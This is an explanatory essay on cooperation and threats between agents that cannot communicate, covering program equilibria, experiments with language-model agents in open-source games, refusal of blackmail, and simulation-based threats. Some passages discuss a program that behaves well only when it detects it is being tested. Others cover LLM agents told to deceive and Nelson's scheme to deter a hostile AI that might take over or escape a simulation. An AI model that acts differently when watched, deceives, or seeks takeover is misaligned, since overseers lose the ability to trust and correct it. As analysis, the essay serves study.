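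CDT does recommend submitting a program that cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot will read the code and respond to it. The conflict arises only if the submitted program itself reasons causally when it runs. That program would defect, FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates and so would defect too, and both players would get 1.

Agents that have never been in contact do not submit programs for each other to read. Each has to infer how the other decides from what it knows about agents in general. Its choice of program therefore has no causal effect on the other's behavior, and CDT no longer has that reason to recommend a cooperative program. To cooperate, an isolated agent must count the logical link between the two decisions as a reason, as it must when facing an exact copy.

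### What FairBot may fail to recognise

FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because the argument from Löb's theorem also works with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects. The proof is for a particular formal system, and Duclaux and colleagues had a computer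 check it.

FairBot can also fail to cooperate with a program that would cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program would cooperate with FairBot, but to prove this, FairBot has to prove that the other program's search will fail. Nobody knows whether that proof fits within FairBot's limit.

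Searching every proof up to a useful length is also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the behaviour of a large neural network.

### Cooperating on simulation

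A program can instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs always do this, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability, ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the simulated program does.

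Suppose programs A and B both work this way, with ε set at 10%. Each draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if it is below 0.1. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. A draws 0.62, so it simulates B. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it simulates A in turn. This second, simulated A draws 0.04 and cooperates outright. The simulated B copies that move, and the real A copies the simulated B, so both cooperate. The real B separately does the same with its own random numbers. It may stop after more or fewer simulations, but it also ends up cooperating.

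The process halts because every new simulation has a 10% chance of being the last. A runs nine simulations on average and has about a 0.5% chance of still running after 50 draws. With ε at 1%, the average rises to 99. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times as a drawback of this approach.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each level of simulation stands in for an earlier round, although the real game is played only once.

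The outright cooperation weakens the deterrent slightly. With ε at 10%, a program that always defects gets 5 in a tenth of cases and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.4, still much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting at random one time in ten is also worse than cooperating, with an average of about 2.92.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)* shows that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would cooperate and the simulating program would copy it. Löb's theorem then applies as before. Two isolated agents could therefore cooperate even if one relied on proofs and the other on simulations.

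The simulation has to show what the other program will really do. A program that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate only then, and defect in the real game. (Whether an agent that cannot tell has reason to fear a simulator is a separate matter, discussed later.)

### The folk theorem and its cost

Program equilibria can support much more than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games. It uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to if it responds to them as well as it can. Provided that the programs are restricted so that they always halt, a set of payoffs can come from a program equilibrium if and only if:

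- the players could produce those payoffs by choosing their strategies independently, and
- every player gets at least its minimax payoff.

The proof uses programs that compare each other's code with the expected code. If all of it matches, each program plays its part in the chosen outcome. If one program differs, the others hold the player who submitted it down to its minimax payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1, so the theorem also allows very unequal outcomes. For example, the first program might cooperate half the time while the second always cooperates. The first player then gets 4 on average and the second gets 1.5. The second player can't do better by switching programs, because the first program defects against any other program, which would leave the second player with at most 1.

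Transparency can even leave one side worse off. In Treutlein's game with a harmful act, described in the previous section, each player gets 3 if both are selfish. The second player could submit a program that does the harmful act unless the first player's program is generous. The first player would then get 2 by being generous and at best −3 by refusing. The second player gets 5 from this arrangement, and the first player's program can keep it in place by being selfish if the second player departs from it. The second player would lose by carrying out its threat, but its program is already committed to it and, in equilibrium, never has to carry it out.

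The theorem doesn't establish which of these equilibria the players should expect. It is also an equilibrium for both programs to always defect, since neither player can gain by changing its program while the other program always defects. Players who prepare for different equilibria may end up punishing each other, a problem covered below in the discussion of mistaken participants.

### What simulation can sustain

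Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing code, so it has the same weakness as the exact-copy program. Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that use simulation can support the same range of outcomes. With three players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If each simulation has a 90% chance of running each of the other two players' programs, it starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

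In Cooper and colleagues' version, a program first randomly chooses how many earlier rounds to imagine. It simulates every program in each of those rounds, giving the simulated programs random numbers that place them earlier in the sequence, so the process must reach a first round and stop. The program then responds to the whole imaginary history. If it stores its results and never repeats a simulation, its average run time is finite.

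The outcomes that simulation-based programs can sustain depend on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any payoffs that give everyone more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Without shared random numbers, they cannot sustain some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. The others can therefore hold a defector to 9, so the folk theorem allows full cooperation.

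Now suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three-quarters of the time. In each of the other programs' simulations, he defects only three-quarters of the time. Without shared random numbers, different programs' simulations often give different results, so the programs often fail to hire a lawyer together. Even if they respond in the way worst for him, he gets about 10.66 on average, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

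This is a problem for isolated agents, who have no obvious source of shared random numbers. The problem disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for such games, simulation can again sustain any payoffs that players can reach independently and that give everyone more than their minimax. They leave open exactly which outcomes are possible in other games.

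### Partial knowledge of the other program

Real agents rarely have each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs they might be facing. They proved that transparency has no effect if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently. If the players don't randomise over programs, the only outcomes they can then sustain are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, knowing how an agent behaves in tests doesn't help if it can recognise the real game and behave differently there.

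They also simulated populations drawn from eight programs, including FairBot. Programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, every population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations ended up cooperating.

With partial transparency, the amount needed for full cooperation depended on how cautious the programs were. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removed. In one set of simulations, the information came from how programs behaved, and a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. No population reached full cooperation at 47% transparency, and all of them did at 48%. When programs needed to be only 50%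 sure, 14% transparency was enough, and when they needed to be certain, full transparency was necessary.

These numbers depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers measured similarity between them, so they can't be read as thresholds for other agents. But they show that cooperation can break down abruptly when knowledge falls only slightly.

### Experiments with people and language models

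A label in a program's code is a poor guide to what the program will do. Filan took part in a tournament for programs that read each other's code, where many entries looked for a string of characters in the opponent's code announcing that it would cooperate. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which, he thought, the winning program contained words that other programs were looking for and defected anyway.

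Language models can now read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether 12 models could predict behaviour from code. They used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

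In a second experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when useful. Each pairing had ten runs, and the agents wrote a new program ten times in each run. Every program received its opponent's current code and played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, the agents could see the opponent's previous code and the results so far.

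One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. The other was the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can gain by taking the other player's coins. All three types generally did best when paired with agents told not to deceive. The other two types moderately exploited these agents, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

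Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents was stable. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. Hutter had earlier found that reinforcement learning agents that could see each other's workings did not settle on cooperation.

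The experiment is only weak evidence about agents without contact, because its players met repeatedly and could respond to earlier matches. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on strategies like tit for tat, which need a record of the opponent's past moves.

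## Threats that fail because refusal is expected

A program that can read another program's code can commit to harming the other as easily as to cooperating with it. A threat is worth making only if its maker thinks the target is likely enough to yield.

### A threat game

Suppose a threatener can build a device in its own region that does something there that the target hates. The device contains a model of the target and presents it with a demand, such as spending some of the target's resources on the threatener's goals. If the model refuses, the device does the harm automatically. No signal passes between the two agents, so the target knows about the device only by working out what the threatener would do. (Targets that never work this out are covered later.)

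Let c be the cost of building the device, g the threatener's gain if the target yields, and e what the threatener loses if the harm goes ahead. If the target will yield with probability q, the threat is worth qg − (1 − q)e − c to the threatener. This is positive only if

q > (e + c) / (g + e).

With invented figures of 10 for g, 2 for e and 1 for c, the threshold is 3/12, or 1/4.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which retaliation raises how likely the target must be to yield for a threat to be worth making. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Making the threat is free, so she profits on average if Bob is more than 1/3 likely to yield. If Bob is certain to respond with a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500, and the threshold rises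 to about 71%. An isolated target could retaliate only in its own region, by harming something there that the threatener cares about.

In the game with the device, suppose that the target loses 10 if it yields and 20 if it is harmed. If both sides choose policies in advance, the payoffs are as follows, with the threatener's first.

| | Target's policy is to yield | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
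| **Threaten** | 9, −10 | −3, −20 |
| **Do not threaten** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two pairs of policies are Nash equilibria. In the first, the threatener threatens and the target yields. The threatener would get 0 instead of 9 if it did not threaten, and the target would lose 20 instead of 10 if it refused. In the second, the threatener does not threaten and the target would refuse if threatened. The threatener would lose 3 by threatening, and the target would gain nothing by changing its policy, because no threat is made.

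Refusing makes sense for the target only if it makes threats less likely. If the threatener threatens refusers with probability r and yielders with probability y, the target loses 20r on average by refusing and 10y by yielding, so refusing is better if refusers are less than half as likely as yielders to face a threat.

A target that waits for a threat before deciding misses this benefit. By then it knows that it faces a threat, so it compares losing 10 with losing 20. If it treats its own choice as a sign of what the device's model will do, it yields. The threatener foresees this and makes the threat, which leads to the first equilibrium. The target can reach the second only if it settles on refusal beforehand or reasons as if it had. Game theorists often discount equilibria like the second because they depend on a response that nobody would want to carry out when the time came.

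### Two blackmail cases

In 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised two cases where the main decision theories differ on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse both. In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. The agent then gets a letter demanding the money.

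CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they reason this way, so she blackmails them. Both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

An FDT agent compares the results of the two possible outputs of her decision function. If it returns "pay" when she holds the letter, the blackmailer will foresee this and she will lose $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer will foresee that too and never start the program. She would therefore refuse even with the letter in her hand, so a perfect predictor never sends it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, with a response to each thing she might observe, but they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

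The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, but she has to be very good. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs the agent $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Above 0.1%, refusing costs more and the FDT agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

The required accuracy is so high because the harm is a thousand times the demand. A threatener can therefore weaken the case for refusal by threatening something worse. It could even profit from mistakes. If a blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.2% of refusers, paying becomes the better policy for an FDT agent, and the blackmailer collects $1,000. A blackmailer accurate enough to make refusal the better policy gets nothing.

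The other case, XOR Blackmail, involves no threat of harm. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true:

- the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or
- the house has termites and she will not pay.

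The letter states this rule. An EDT agent who receives it pays, because paying would show that she has no termites and refusing would show that she has them. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. Someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because she also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the letter comes.

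CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because neither thinks paying affects the termites. An EDT agent who chose her policy before any letter arrived would also refuse, because she would see that paying only adds to her expected losses.

| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Pays | Refuses |
| **EDT** | Pays | Pays |
| **FDT** | Refuses | Refuses |

### What changes without causal contact

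A CDT agent pays the mechanical blackmailer because the payment stops the program, but an isolated target can't stop a device in another region. An isolated CDT target therefore treats the distant harm as already settled, like the termites, and doesn't yield. This assumes the target is sure it isn't the model inside the device, a possibility the next section discusses.

A CDT threatener wouldn't build the device, because building it can't cause a distant target to do anything. Isolated threats can therefore work only between agents who treat non-causal links as reasons to act, and these are the same agents who can cooperate at a distance.

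An EDT agent that decides after working out that the device exists is the most vulnerable to the threat. It yields because yielding would be good news about what the device will do, which is also why it pays when it receives the termite letter. A CDT agent avoids this but also gives up the gains from distant cooperation. Policy-based theories are meant to secure those gains while refusing threats, but they can do both only if threateners adjust to the refusal.

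### Is it rational to go through with a refusal?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who cannot deceive each other and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. The others could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", who ignore every threat, even when this is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller would not threaten someone he knew to be a threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and would gain nothing.

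Parfit then described a case where this protection fails. Two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that could destroy it. He becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him. The other frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. But one day the man with the bomb forgets that the other has changed and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat.

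The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that an agent should choose among whole courses of action. In his example, a farmer needs his neighbour's help with the harvest and can get it only by sincerely assuring the neighbour that he will help in return. When the farmer's turn comes, helping brings him no further benefit. Gauthier held that the farmer still has sufficient reason to help, because giving the assurance and keeping it is the best course he could have chosen.

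Parfit thought this was more plausible for promises than for threats. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he reported that Gauthier had at first accepted that refusing the coconut was rational, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition they know has made their lives worse. Parfit then changed the example so that being a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life. Since the disposition had still done the man more good than harm, Gauthier's revised standard implied that he should let himself be blown up.

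In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a similar objection to FDT. He imagines a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face such a choice again. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible at predicting who will pay, so even a committed refuser might be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks the person should obviously pay, because being the kind of person who is rarely blackmailed doesn't help someone who has already received the demand.

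He accepts that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He also points out that which theory does better depends on the comparison. Among people who have already received a blackmail demand, those who follow CDT lose less, but FDT agents may lose less over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the rationality community, where FDT originated, take it very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

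A threat can fail without anyone settling this dispute, because the threatener only has to expect refusal, for whatever reason. Schwarz notes that a CDT agent with a vengeful streak would also deter blackmailers. If the target in the threat game hated giving in so much that yielding lowered its payoff by more than 10 extra units, it would rather suffer the harm than prevent it by yielding. It would therefore refuse without following any unusual decision theory.

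### Yielding some of the time

A policy of always refusing is harmful if a threatener makes a mistake. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, proposes yielding with a probability just low enough that the threatener gains nothing by threatening. He credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explained it in a work of fiction.

Samin starts with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair but the first offers only $4. If the second player accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better with a fair offer. For an offer of $1, the probability is just under 5/9. Rejecting every offer below $5 also encourages fair offers, but the second player then gets nothing whenever the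 first makes a low one.

In Samin's version of chicken, both drivers get 2 on average if they toss a coin to decide who swerves. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. Against someone committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The drivers would then crash only 3% of the time, but the committed driver would still average 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss.

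In the threat game above, the target could yield 24% of the time, just below the threshold of 1/4. The threatener would then lose 0.12 on average by making the threat. A target that is threatened anyway loses 17.6 on average, instead of the 20 it would lose by always refusing. The improvement is small because the threatener loses so little by carrying out the harm that the target still has to refuse most of the time.

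The proposal helps much more when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer profits on average only if the agent pays more than about 99.9% of the time. If the agent pays 99.8% of the time, the blackmailer loses about $1,000 on average.

This works only if the threatener cannot predict the random choice. A blackmailer who could predict it would threaten the agent only when the agent was going to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing a different problem, distinguish truly random coins from pseudorandom numbers, which a good enough predictor can foresee.

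An isolated threatener also can't see the result of the target's random choice. But if it knows the target refuses 76% of the time, it can set its device to do the harm with 76% probability. The average payoffs are then the same as before.

The target must also know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Suppose it yields 24% of the time because it thinks the threatener would lose 2 by carrying out the harm, but the real loss is 0.5. The threat is then worth making if the target yields more than about 14% of the time, and at 24% the threatener can expect to gain about 1. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to always refuse. If it knows a little, it should yield with a probability low enough that it can be sure the threatener won't gain from the threat.

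### The threatener can also commit

A refusal policy works only if the threatener adjusts to it. But the threatener can decide not to adjust, just as the target did in adopting the policy. It could threaten everyone, including those it expects to refuse, hoping that targets will see this and give in. Parfit remarks that the man with the bomb was foolish not to have threatened to ignore any change in the other person's dispositions.

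DiGiovanni (2023) develops this objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He asks why a target should be confident that the other side will choose its best response, when the target itself avoids responding to the other side's policy to avoid being exploited. If neither adjusts, the threatener loses 3 and the target loses 20. As in chicken, each side wants the other to give way.

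The problem remains under updateless reasoning. Two updateless agents may both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, because taking it into account would weaken their bargaining positions. Each then chooses without knowing what the other will do, and since they may start with different expectations, nothing guarantees that their policies will be compatible.

Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on the threatener's policy. If the threatener is certain to make the threat whatever the target's policy is, the target loses 20 by refusing and 10 by yielding, so an FDT agent yields. This is like facing a blackmailer whose error rate is too high.

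It is not clear that better prediction helps the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee refusal and make no threat, or the target might foresee the threatener's commitment and give in. If only one side predicts well, the other may even have the advantage, because it can commit and rely on the better predictor to notice.

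In the threat game, suppose that each side might face an opponent who never adjusts. For the threatener, committing is better than making no threat if the chance that the target will refuse regardless is below 3/4. For the target, committing to refuse is better than yielding if the chance that the threatener will threaten regardless is below 1/2. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will never adjust, both will commit and the harm will go ahead. (Races to commit first are covered in a later section.)

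Samin replies that targets should treat a threatener the same way whether or not it has made itself unable to adjust. He compares a threatener that can't adjust to a stone with "Threat" written on it. If targets gave in to such threateners, agents would have a reason to make themselves unable to adjust.

A commenter on Samin's post objected that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder, so agents have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin answered that drivers should swerve for a boulder that rolled down naturally, but not for one that somebody set rolling to make them swerve. To follow this advice, a target has to know how the threatener came to be the way it is. An isolated target can judge this only from what it knows about how such agents arise.

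This reply also doesn't stop threateners from committing themselves in the same way. They could decide to ignore how targets came to be refusers. The symmetry breaks only if refusing is more attractive to targets than committing is to threateners.

One possible reason is correlated choice. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent may see its own decision to make threats as evidence that others will threaten it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be the threatener or the target in the game above. The threatener gains 9 and the target loses 10, so the agent loses 0.5 on average if everyone threatens and everyone yields, and nothing if nobody makes threats.

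An updateless agent might therefore give up threats even after learning that it is the threatener. This argument requires the agents' decisions to be strongly correlated. It doesn't apply to an agent that considers itself unlike its targets, or to one that knows it will always be the threatener and is willing to use that knowledge.

Targets also have a common interest in making threats unprofitable, and they could support each other by retaliating. Another commenter on Samin's post said that cooperation among targets might favour refusal, but that other asymmetries could favour threateners. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because fair demands are acceptable to more agents and so carry less risk. But he sees no guarantee that every capable agent will reason this way. Refusal can therefore deter threats, but a target can't be certain that it will.

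### Telling threats from hard bargains

A refuser also has to recognise threats, and it will lose good trades if it treats too many offers as threats. Parfit, much like Schelling, counts "I shall do X unless you do Y" as a threat if doing X would be worse for both people. By this definition, someone who refuses to cooperate unless he gets the largest share is making a threat, though people often do this when they bargain.

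The two civilisations from earlier each get 10 if both are selfish and about 14.1 if both split their 100 units of resources evenly. Suppose the first will cooperate only if 60 units in each region go to its own goal and 40 to the second's. The first then gets about 15.5 and the second about 12.6. If the second treats this as a threat and refuses, it gets only 10.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* tries to distinguish trade from extortion by comparing each outcome with a default, such as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, while in extortion one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it hands something over. By this test, the unequal split is a trade, since both civilisations do better than if they were selfish.

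The default can be hard to identify, however, and the distinction doesn't always match what people consider legitimate. The essay gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If an egoist's default is to walk away, such a law is technically extortion, but most people have reason to support it. The essay suggests that a practice's effect on the average agent may be what matters.

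An agent might also change its default so that others will reward it for giving up the new one. Suppose a civilisation offers to abandon an industry that a distant civilisation hates, in exchange for help with its own goals. The offer is a trade if it would have built the industry anyway, but if it came to want the industry because others would help it in exchange for stopping, accepting the offer encourages more agents to acquire such wants.

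Samin counts this as a threat, but does not count a lender's warning that it will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying. The lender acts in its own interest and did not acquire that interest to pressure the borrower. A commenter pointed out that someone who refused every such demand as a threat would soon lose their home.

Yielding with a limited probability reduces the losses from classification errors. In the unequal-split example, the second civilisation could accept with 75% probability. The first would then average just under 14.1, so it would gain nothing by asking for more than an even split. The second would average about 12, more than the 10 it would get by always refusing.

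But the second civilisation still has to decide what the first would get from fair treatment. For the unequal split, it used the 14.1 from an even division. For a threat, it would use 0, which is what the threatener gets by leaving the target alone. So Treutlein's problem of choosing a baseline for bargaining comes up again. If both sides follow Samin's rule but disagree about what is fair, they will sometimes reject deals that would have benefited both.

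One commenter argued that in complicated situations these losses could be almost as bad as those from never giving in. Agents in contact could reduce the losses by revising their ideas of fairness after seeing many offers fail, although the commenter worried that this would make the agents exploitable again. Isolated agents never find out which offers failed, so they can't learn a common standard this way.

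## Threats from a possible simulator

In the previous section, the device contains a model of the target, and the target knows that it isn't that model. A target that is unsure of this may have a reason to yield, even if it follows CDT. If it is the model, its answer decides whether the device does the harm, so by yielding it avoids a loss of 20, and it gives up only simulated resources, which is no loss. If it is the original, it loses 10 by yielding and changes nothing in the threatener's region. It should therefore yield if the chance that it is the model is above 1/3. The threatener still can't causally affect the original, and relies on the original's doubt about which of the two it is.

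### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives the standard case. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

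Dr. Evil might reply that he doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but Elga thinks Dr. Evil can't be sure that he isn't one. He remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but so does Dup, whose memories of this are misleading.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup. He defends a general principle of indifference between predicaments that feel the same from the inside and belong to the same possible world. Without the second condition, everyone would have to think they were as likely to be a deceived brain in a vat as to be living the life they seem to live.

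His argument uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate wake up in the same subjective state. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

1. The chance of heads is 10%.
2. If Al learned that he was Al, the chance of heads would still be 10%, because the researchers make a duplicate however the coin lands.
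3. If Al learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, the chance of heads would again be 10%.

The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads", and the third implies the same of "duplicate and tails". So the two tails cases are equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each of the heads cases. The probability of being Al is therefore 50%.

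Elga acknowledges that the third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, he imagines that the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone with these memories was going to wake up either way, so waking up tells Al nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memories, he would know in advance that whoever woke up would confidently conclude that the coin had landed heads, however unlikely that was. A critic can answer that waking up is uninformative only if Al has no more reason to think he is Al than to think he is the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

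Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, because having no idea which of two people one is differs from knowing that the odds are even. He also argues that such principles, including Elga's, lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

Surrender can be rational even if Dr. Evil thinks he probably isn't Dup. If torture would be 99 times as bad for him as giving up his plan, a chance of more than 1% that he is Dup is enough. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but is "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in the same subjective state as his own, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have to conclude that he was probably one of those brains and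 should not surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

### Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed "AI Deterrence", which uses the same kind of doubt to restrain a hostile artificial intelligence. People worried about such an AI would publicly promise that, if they come through safely, they will later simulate AIs that have turned on their makers. They would reward or punish each simulated AI according to how it treats the simulated humans. A hostile AI that learns of the promise can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Later that year, in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson noted the similarity to Dr. Evil's case and guessed that Elga himself would not surrender, though he admitted that nobody could test the guess.

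The people making the promise and the hostile AI never meet. If the AI takes over, nobody is left to keep the promise, and if someone does keep it, the AI it was meant for never existed except as a simulation. Unlike in Dr. Evil's case, the original and the copies may therefore belong to different possible worlds, and Elga's principle covers only duplicates in the same one.

Suppose the AI thinks humans had a 20% chance of coming through safely and would then run 100 copies of it. If only one of the two outcomes is real, the AI might conclude that it is 20% likely to be a copy, however many copies there would be. The probability rises to about 96% if the AI gives more weight to worlds that contain more agents in its position. It is also about 96% if the universe is so large that both outcomes happen somewhere in these proportions, because the AI can then count the copies and the originals.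 Running more copies therefore raises this probability only on some views about self-location or the size of the universe.

### A numerical case

A participant in a LessWrong forum discussion of Nelson's proposal gave these payoffs for an agent that doesn't know whether it is real.

| | Agent is real | Agent is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | −10 | +10 |
| **Defect** | +50 | −100 |

If s is the probability that the agent is a copy, complying is worth −10(1 − s) + 10s, or 20s − 10. Defecting is worth 50(1 − s) − 100s, or 50 − 150s. Complying is better when s is above 6/17, or about 35%. When s is 50%, complying is worth 0 and defecting is worth −25.

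Another participant said they would defy the simulator anyway, because what happens to a copy cannot change reality, and the copies, having the same goals, would willingly suffer so that the original could win. The first participant suggested representing this attitude by multiplying the payoffs in the simulation by 0.001. The agent then complies only if it is more than 99.8% sure that it is a copy. If it were equally likely to be a copy or the original, complying would make sense only if it gave the copy's payoffs at least 6/11 of the weight of real ones.

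Whether such a discount is reasonable depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants to control the real world has a reason to apply it. Nelson's critics and defenders also discussed an AI whose only goal is to complete a certain calculation. A calculation run inside a simulation is still a real calculation, so this AI would lose something it valued if the simulator stopped the program.

### From a threat to a trade

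This example is a threat because most of the pressure comes from the loss of 100. Refusing could again be the better policy if the simulator would copy only agents it expected to comply. An agent known to refuse would get 50 and never be copied, while one known to comply would lose 10 in reality and gain 10 as a copy.

Other participants, including one who posted as norman noman, reworked Nelson's proposal as a trade. A hostile AI that wins spares the humans, and in return a friendly AI that wins elsewhere does some of what the hostile one wanted. Each predicts the other by simulating it. This version can work even if the hostile AI knows where it is, provided it cares about what happens in places it can't reach.

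If the simulator gives up the punishment, so that a copy that defects gets 0 instead of −100, the agent in the example complies only when s is above 6/7. To bring the threshold back to 6/17, the simulator has to raise the reward from 10 to 110. But an agent that refuses threats has no reason to refuse this offer. With one copy for each original, a policy of complying then brings 100 in total, compared with 50 for defecting.

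### How Nelson thought it could fail

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways the proposal could fail. The simulations might be too expensive, survivors might not bother to run them, or a simulated AI might escape. Future ethical rules might forbid creating intelligent beings for this purpose, or there might never have been a real chance of a good outcome.

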